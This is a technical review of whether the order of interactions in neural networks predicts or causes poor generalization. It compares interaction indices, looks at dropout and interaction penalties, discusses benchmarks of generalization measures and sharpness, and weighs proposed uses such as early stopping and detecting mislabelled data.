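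Later papers report exponents from 0.9 to 2.2, which adds to the uncertainty. Without the constant factor in front, the lowest exponent gives about 8 salient interactions for ten variables and the highest gives about 158. For 100 variables, the results differ by a factor of about 400. The exponents aren't interchangeable measurements of one constant. They may come from different networks, or some may include the theorem's correction term while others leave it out.

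### Other ways to divide the output

The matching theorem shows that AND effects can reproduce every output of a network, but Fourier terms can too. Other interaction indices from game theory divide the output in still other ways.

The Shapley–Taylor index, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2020, requires the researcher to choose a maximum order. Below that order, the index equals the AND effect. At the maximum order, the index for each set also includes an equal share of every larger interaction that contains the set. Faith-Shap, which Tsai and colleagues proposed in 2022, instead finds the interactions up to a maximum order that best approximate all the masked outputs, with more weight on masks that leave very few or very many variables in place.

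The three-variable example from the start has AND effects of 1 for a, 0.5 for b, 1.5 for ab and 1 for abc. Its strength at each order depends on the method used to measure it.

| Method | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND effects | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Shapley–Taylor, maximum order 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | – |
| Faith-Shap, maximum order 2 | 1.33 | 3 | – |
| Fourier terms | 1.88 | 0.75 | 0.13 |

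Every row describes the same function. Shapley–Taylor divides the triple's effect equally among the three pairs. Faith-Shap gives the pairs even more and lowers the single effects to compensate. The function looks simplest in Fourier terms, with about two thirds of its strength at order 1, because an AND among k variables contributes only $1/2^k$ of its effect to each Fourier term.

Ren, Gao and colleagues cite Sundararajan's and Tsai's interaction indices when they say that researchers commonly ignore very high orders. But the maximum order in these indices is a choice about how to summarize a function. Both indices move the effects of larger sets of inputs to smaller ones, so they provide no evidence that trained networks lack complex interactions.

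Fourier terms would help test the noise objection. With ten variables, each term averages all 1,024 outputs with different signs, so independent errors give every term the same variance, σ²/1,024. Researchers could calculate these terms from the outputs they already use for AND effects. If similarity between training and test data still fell with order, noise that grows with order couldn't be the reason. High-order terms might still be weaker than low-order ones, so this test would also need the split-half control.

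### Tests that would settle the dispute

The most informative test would use three equal-sized groups of images from one class, two from the training set and one from the test set. Researchers would measure how similar the training groups are to each other and to the test group, using both AND effects and Fourier terms. If complex interactions generalize worse, similarity to the test group should fall faster with order than similarity between the training groups, in both descriptions. If both similarities fall at the same rate, the published decline comes from the measurement.

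The groups must be large enough to detect a difference. If errors in the outputs are independent, an average at order 5 needs 16 times as many images as one at order 1 to be equally precise, and an average at order 10 needs 512 times as many. If the order-1 average uses 50 images, the others need 800 and 25,600. At the 35 to 40 seconds per input that Ren, Zhang and colleagues report, processing 25,600 images would take about eleven days on one graphics card. CIFAR-10 has only 1,000 test images per class, so researchers would need a larger dataset or would have to stop at about order 5.

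A second test would use complex patterns that are known to generalize. Researchers could add ten small marks to images, then train one network on a class that requires all ten marks and another on a class that requires any one of them. The test images would follow the same rules. Once both networks had learned their rules, a sound measure should show high similarity at order 10 in both. A low score would mean that the measure gives complex patterns low scores even when they generalize.

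Both tests should use several baselines and several samples of patches, with separate results for ANDs and ORs. The two-phase experiments need the same checks on every saved copy of the network, since a baseline or threshold that works well at the end of training may not work at the start.

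## Whether interaction order predicts or controls generalization

Even if better measurements confirmed that complex interactions usually generalize worse than simple ones, it would be unclear whether learning them causes a network to do badly on new data. Preventing the network from learning complex interactions should help if they are the cause, but might do nothing or do harm if they only accompany overfitting. Even if they aren't the cause, interaction order could be useful as long as it predicted which of several networks would do best on new data.

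### Removing interactions from the output

He and colleagues looked for a cause by editing the outputs of networks. They had already sorted salient interactions by whether each one also appeared, with the same sign, in a second network trained on the test set. Let $G_S$ be 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't. They computed a new output

$$\tilde v(x) = v(x) - \sum_{S\ \text{salient}} (1-G_S)\, I_S ,$$

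turned it back into a probability, and recalculated the training and test losses.

They did this for nine pairings of network and dataset. VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 classified Tiny-ImageNet photographs, and another VGG-16 classified birds. BERT-Medium, BERT-Large, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.1-8B judged the sentiment of SST-2 sentences. The loss gap shrank considerably, mainly because the training loss rose, while the test loss hardly changed. From this, He and colleagues conclude that non-generalizable interactions directly cause the gap. They present the results only in a figure, without numbers.

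The method itself produces part of this result. The second network was trained on the test images and their labels, so it usually classifies them correctly. On a test image, the effects found only in the original network therefore often push towards a wrong answer, and removing them does no harm. The second network has never seen the training images. On those, the effects found only in the original network are often what that network memorized to classify the image correctly, so removing them raises the training loss.

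For example, a training image might have a score of 5, with 3 from shared interactions and 2 from unshared ones. Removing the unshared ones raises its loss from 0.007 to 0.049. If the unshared effects on a test image cancel out, its loss stays the same. The gap between training and test loss shrinks, but the network is no better on new images.

The result wasn't inevitable, though. If a network had overfit by making shared interactions stronger on its training images than on new ones, the gap would have remained after the removal. Two controls would show how much the finding adds: removing randomly chosen interactions of the same total strength, and calculating the test loss on images that neither network has trained on.

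Even with these controls, the experiment wouldn't test the effect of order, because He and colleagues chose which interactions to remove without regard to order. To test that, they would have to remove all interactions above, say, order 5, whether or not they generalize, and compare the result with removing equally strong interactions of lower order.

### How dropout weakens interactions

A more direct approach is to change what a network learns. Dropout, a common remedy for overfitting, sets a random selection of values to zero at each training step, so that the network can't depend too heavily on any particular combination of them. Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2020), in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*, analysed this independently of the Shanghai group. If dropout removes each value with probability p, all k members of an interaction survive together with probability

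$$(1-p)^k .$$

They prove that dropout on the inputs shrinks the expected contribution of a product of k variables by this factor. It also shrinks the part of the training signal that comes from such an effect, so the network learns complex effects more slowly. At p = 0.5, a single variable keeps 50% of its effect and a product of four keeps 6.25%. (The paper's text gives 12.5% for four variables, which doesn't match its formula.)

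They define an interaction differently from the group, as the part of the output's variance over the whole data distribution that a set of variables explains and no smaller set can. But the same factor applies exactly to AND interactions if dropout replaces the dropped input variables with the baseline used for masking and leaves the others unchanged. For an OR interaction, the factor is $1-p^k$, because one surviving variable is enough to trigger it.

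| Order | Share of an AND effect left at p = 0.5 | Share of an OR effect left at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 4 | 6.25% | 93.75% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Dropout therefore disfavours patterns that need every part and favours patterns that still work when some parts are missing. If dropout improves generalization, that result supports the claim about complex ANDs but not the claim about order in general, because a complex OR survives dropout better than a simple one.

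Lengerich and colleagues also argue that the shrinkage roughly cancels the growth in the number of possible interactions, but the cancellation is loose. With 25 variables and p = 0.5, the number of possible interactions times the survival probability rises from 12.5 at order 1 to about 4,225 at order 8 before it falls.

#### Data with and without real interactions

One experiment tested how dropout affects false patterns by training networks on 1,500 examples with 25 random input variables and random target values, so anything the networks learned was spurious. In networks with 32 neurons per hidden layer, dropout on either the inputs or the hidden neurons weakened the learned effects, especially the complex ones. With 128 neurons per layer, dropout on the inputs still worked well, but dropout on the neurons had little effect. Dropout on neurons weakens interactions among many neurons, but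 an interaction among many input variables might pass through only a few neurons.

Weight decay had a modest, similar effect, but at strengths above 0.2 the networks learned only constant functions. Dropout therefore seems to affect interactions in a way that penalizing large weights doesn't.

Lengerich and colleagues tested dropout on a text classification task in which the complex patterns were real. They added k random numbers to each document and a new class that was correct whenever all k numbers exceeded 0.5. They report that the best dropout rate fell as k rose, from 0.375 for k = 1 to 0.25 for k = 2 and 0.125 for k = 3. This trend is weak evidence because, for k = 3, accuracy was between 39% and 41% at every rate from 0 to 0.5, and their table marks 0.25 as the best rate instead of 0.125. The tasks also differ in more than the order of the pattern, since the new class covers half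 of the documents when k is 1 but only an eighth when k is 3.

Their result on demand for shared bicycles in New York is clearer. The data contain real interactions of orders 2 and 3 between factors such as the hour and the day of the week. The best dropout rate was zero, and networks with high rates generalized worse. Suppressing interactions therefore hurts generalization when the task needs them. This means that high order doesn't cause poor generalization on all data, although complex interactions may do harm where most of them are accidental.

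### Penalizing interactions directly

Quanshi Zhang's group has also used interactions to improve training. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View*, added a penalty on interactions to the training loss. They measured how much two values inside a network contribute jointly, averaged over contexts of all sizes. In terms of AND effects, this is

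$$I(i,j) = \sum_{S \ni i,j} \frac{I(S)}{|S|-1},$$

where the sum runs over every set that contains both i and j. Their penalty is the average absolute value over pairs. A single AND interaction of order k with an effect of 1 adds 1/(k − 1) to each of its pairs, or k/2 in total, so an interaction among ten values counts five times as much as one between two. The penalty is heavier on complex interactions, but it also covers the simplest pairs.

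Computing this exactly during training would be far too slow. Instead, they draw two random groups A and B, each with 5% of a layer's values, and a random context S, and penalize the square of

$$v(S\cup A\cup B) - v(S\cup A) - v(S\cup B) + v(S).$$

This needs only four outputs per draw. Training AlexNet took 23 minutes, compared with 11 using dropout, and training VGG-11 took 29 minutes, compared with 12.

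They used only 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, to make overfitting worse. The following results are for two of the networks.

| Network | Treatment | Interaction strength (× 10⁻⁷) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | none | 21.73 | 66.2% |
| AlexNet | dropout, rate 0.5 | 8.39 | 67.5% |
| AlexNet | penalty, weight 500 | 0.50 | 70.0% |
| AlexNet | penalty, weight 1,000 | 0.23 | 64.3% |
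| VGG-11 | none | 9.26 | 61.9% |
| VGG-11 | dropout, rate 0.5 | 8.01 | 60.9% |
| VGG-11 | dropout, rate 0.9 | 2.69 | 28.5% |
| VGG-11 | penalty, weight 1,000 | 0.01 | 66.3% |

The penalty at its best weight beat dropout in both networks, even after Zhang and colleagues tried five dropout rates. It also raised the accuracy of a VGG-19 on Tiny-ImageNet from 37.6% to 45.2% and of a BERT model on a tenth of SST-2 from 76.3% to 78.0%. On CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, the gains were less than one percentage point. The accuracy tables mostly compare the best of several penalty weights with a single dropout rate and show no spread across repeated runs, so the small differences may not mean much.

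These results show that a penalty on interactions can improve generalization when data is scarce, but not that weaker interactions cause the improvement. In VGG-11, every increase in the dropout rate weakened the interactions and lowered the accuracy, while the penalty weakened them far more and raised the accuracy. If interaction strength controlled generalization by itself, the two methods shouldn't have opposite effects. Dropout and the penalty each change other things about a network, and one of those might explain the difference.

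The role of order is even less certain. Zhang and colleagues found that interactions in small contexts made up most of the total strength, and that both dropout and the penalty weakened them. The improvement could come partly from weakening these simple interactions. Comparing a penalty on AND effects above a chosen order with an equally strong penalty on those below it would show whether order matters.

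### How researchers test predictors of generalization

Interaction order doesn't have to affect how well a network generalizes to predict it. Researchers have tested many other quantities as predictors, and these tests are harder than they might seem.

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained more than 10,000 image networks and calculated over 40 measures for them. In the main experiment, they varied seven settings, including depth, width, learning rate and dropout, with three values of each. This gave 3⁷ = 2,187 networks, which they trained on CIFAR-10 until the training loss reached about 0.01. For any two networks, a good measure μ should be higher for the one with the larger gap g between test error and training error. They scored each measure with Kendall's rank correlation,

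$$\tau = \text{average over pairs of}\;\; \operatorname{sign}(\mu_1-\mu_2)\cdot\operatorname{sign}(g_1-g_2).$$

The score is 1 if the measure ranks every pair correctly, 0 if it does only as well as chance, and −1 if it ranks every pair incorrectly.

A measure can score well for a trivial reason, such as detecting only a network's depth. Jiang and colleagues calculate that such a measure, guessing at random between networks of equal depth, would have a τ of 0.362. They therefore also compared networks that differ in a single setting, and averaged the results over the seven settings. The depth measure gets only 0.11 on this second score, Ψ.

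| Measure | τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, scaled to the size of each parameter | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Path norm, from products of weights along paths through the network | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Inverse margin (the margin is the right class's lead over the runner-up) | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Number of parameters | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Bound from the product of the layers' spectral norms | −0.54 | −0.43 |

Sharpness measures how easily small changes to the parameters raise the training loss. Its τ of 0.48 means it ranked about 74% of pairs correctly. The spectral bound ranked most pairs in the wrong order, even though it comes from a mathematical theory of generalization.

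Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) argue in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* that averages hide failures. A measure that is always right in nine situations and always wrong in a tenth has an average error of only 10%, but it fails as an explanation of generalization, because a theory should hold across all the cases it claims to cover. They therefore judged each measure by its worst case. A case was a pair of settings that differed in one respect, such as a depth of 2 or 3, with ten training runs for each.

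The researchers made about 1.6 million comparisons with 24 measures. Every measure had at least one case in which it predicted the wrong direction of change in generalization in every run. Most measures handled changes in the amount of training data well, but all of them failed in some cases when depth or width changed. Noise can also easily mislead such comparisons. Of 4,000 cases in which only the width changed, the researchers kept 328, because in the rest the differences in generalization were too small to distinguish from chance.

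#### Interaction order has a different kind of evidence

It's unclear whether anyone has tested interaction order this way. Jiang and colleagues don't include it in their list of families of measures, and Dziugaite and colleagues derived their measures from that list. The paper by He and colleagues doesn't compare their measure with sharpness, margins or compression bounds.

Jiang and colleagues require that a measure have no access to held-out data, since otherwise one could simply use the test error. The measure of He and colleagues wouldn't meet this requirement, because their second network learns from the test set. The average order of a network's interactions on its training images would.

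Much of the evidence for order comes from comparisons that Jiang and colleagues warn against. They consider it artificial to compare networks trained on different shares of random labels, because the conclusions may not carry over to normal data. They also stop training all networks at the same training loss, because otherwise that loss could predict the generalization gap. In the two-phase experiments, which follow a network through training, the training loss falls while the gap grows, so evidence for order would have to show that it predicts the gap better than the training loss does.

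Dropout could also make interaction order and the generalization gap change together without any direct link between them. In the networks of Jiang and colleagues, more dropout usually meant a smaller gap, and dropout also weakens complex AND interactions. Order would therefore probably predict the gap well when only the dropout rate varies.

Dziugaite and colleagues give an example of a quantity that predicts generalization without causing it. A support vector machine separates two classes with a flat boundary, and the guarantee on its performance on new data depends on the size of its weights. Doubling all the weights after training changes their size but none of the machine's predictions. Interaction order can also change without affecting any prediction, for example when researchers divide the input more finely.

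A proper test of order is feasible. Ren, Zhang and colleagues needed 35 to 40 seconds per input. At that speed, measuring 50 inputs in each of 2,187 networks would take about 44 to 51 days on one graphics card, or about a week on eight, if the networks were similar in size. Researchers would have to mask the original images so that every network had the same input variables.

### Where the rival measures stand now

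Sharpness remains the leading candidate. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (June 2026) calls it one of the most prominent and empirically successful measures, and researchers are still refining it. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) reports that a new version tracks the gap between training and test loss more closely than older ones on several tasks, including a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. But the new version has an adjustable parameter, and the comparison uses the value that gave the highest correlation. Anyone predicting the gap for a new network would have to choose that value beforehand.

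Sharpness also depends on how far one moves the parameters. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) includes a version that tries several distances and takes the largest sharpness relative to the distance. Interaction order has a similar weakness because it depends on the choice of baselines and thresholds, so neither measure has an obvious advantage in this respect.

Several researchers now doubt that a single measure is enough to explain generalization. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which comes from Michigan State University and not the Shanghai group, tested sixteen pairings of a sharpness measure with a complexity measure. Well-chosen pairs explained generalization well across a range of settings, but some failures remained. The paper leaves open whether these call for better measurements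 or additional factors.

This suggests that it is more useful to ask whether order improves predictions after accounting for sharpness than whether it beats sharpness. Ren, Deng and colleagues argued that complex interactions are especially sensitive to noise in a network's parameters, and sharpness measures sensitivity to changes in those parameters, so order and sharpness may largely capture the same information. If order adds nothing to the predictions, it might still help describe what a sharp network has learned, but using it to predict the gap would require a lot of computation for no gain in accuracy.

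### Early stopping

He et al. suggest using interactions to decide when to stop training, but report no experiment in which they did so. The usual method is to set aside some labelled examples and stop when the loss on them stops improving. Checking 10,000 such examples takes 10,000 network outputs. Measuring the interactions of 50 inputs with ten variables each takes 51,200 outputs, plus the work of splitting them into ANDs and ORs. The measure He et al. use also requires a second network trained on labelled held-out data, which a developer could instead use to calculate the loss directly.

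Measuring order on the training images alone could be more useful, because it needs no held-out data. In medicine, for example, labelled examples can be so scarce that a developer wants to train on all of them. But stopping as soon as order rises would be too early, since test accuracy is often still improving, and it would rule out any later recovery of the kind seen in double descent. A fair trial would fix the stopping rule in advance and compare the final test accuracy with that of ordinary early stopping, which would train on less data because it holds some out.

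### Finding overfitted examples

Another proposed use is to find training examples that a network has memorized, such as mislabelled ones. Zhang and colleagues gave 5% of training images wrong labels and measured pairwise interaction strength. It was about 68% higher on the mislabelled images than on the others for a ResNet-44 on MNIST and 81% higher for a ResNet-34 on CelebA, but only 12% higher for a ResNet-34 on Tiny-ImageNet.

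A difference in averages doesn't guarantee a good detector. If 50 of 1,000 images had wrong labels, a threshold that caught 80% of them but also flagged 10% of the others would flag 40 mislabelled images and 95 correctly labelled ones. About 70% of its warnings would then be false. Zhang and colleagues report only averages, so the actual error rates are unknown. The group's work on confusing samples suggests that a single network's warnings might depend largely on its starting parameters, in which case a developer would have to combine several networks.

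Checking images by their interaction order is also slow. At the speed that Ren, Zhang and colleagues report, checking all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images once would take 20 to 23 days on one graphics card. Training already computes each image's loss, and mislabelled images tend to have a high loss early on, so the extra computation would be worthwhile only if it found mislabelled images that can't be found from the loss.

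### Making the measurement cheaper

Each additional variable doubles the number of masked inputs, so faster computers allow only a few more variables. Larger inputs require a less detailed measure.

One option is to sample, as Zhang and colleagues did to estimate the strength of pairwise interactions among the 256 cells of an image grid, which would be impossible to compute exactly. With more than 500 samples, repeated estimates of an image's average strength differed by less than 10%. Their method gives the strength of pairs but not a separate total for each order of AND interaction.

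Another option is to compute only the simple interactions. Computing the AND effect of a pair takes four network outputs, and computing all AND effects up to order 2 among 100 variables takes 5,051. Subtracting these effects and the fully masked output from the output on the full input gives the net effect of all the more complex interactions. But this total would miss complex interactions that cancel out, and the group considers such interactions typical of overfitting. The shortcut also works only for AND effects, because the group's method of splitting the output between ANDs and ORs uses all the masked outputs.

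Lengerich and colleagues train decision trees to imitate a network, without masking. Each tree can use one variable in the first stage, two in the second and three in the third, and each stage fits what the previous one left over. The variance that each stage explains shows how much the network depends on interactions of that order. In tests on known functions of five variables, the method exaggerated the complex interactions when given 100 samples and was much more accurate with 10,000. It produces one profile for a whole dataset, which could be enough to compare networks or choose a dropout rate. It can't pick out a single mislabelled image, which is where the group's measurement on individual inputs would be most valuable.
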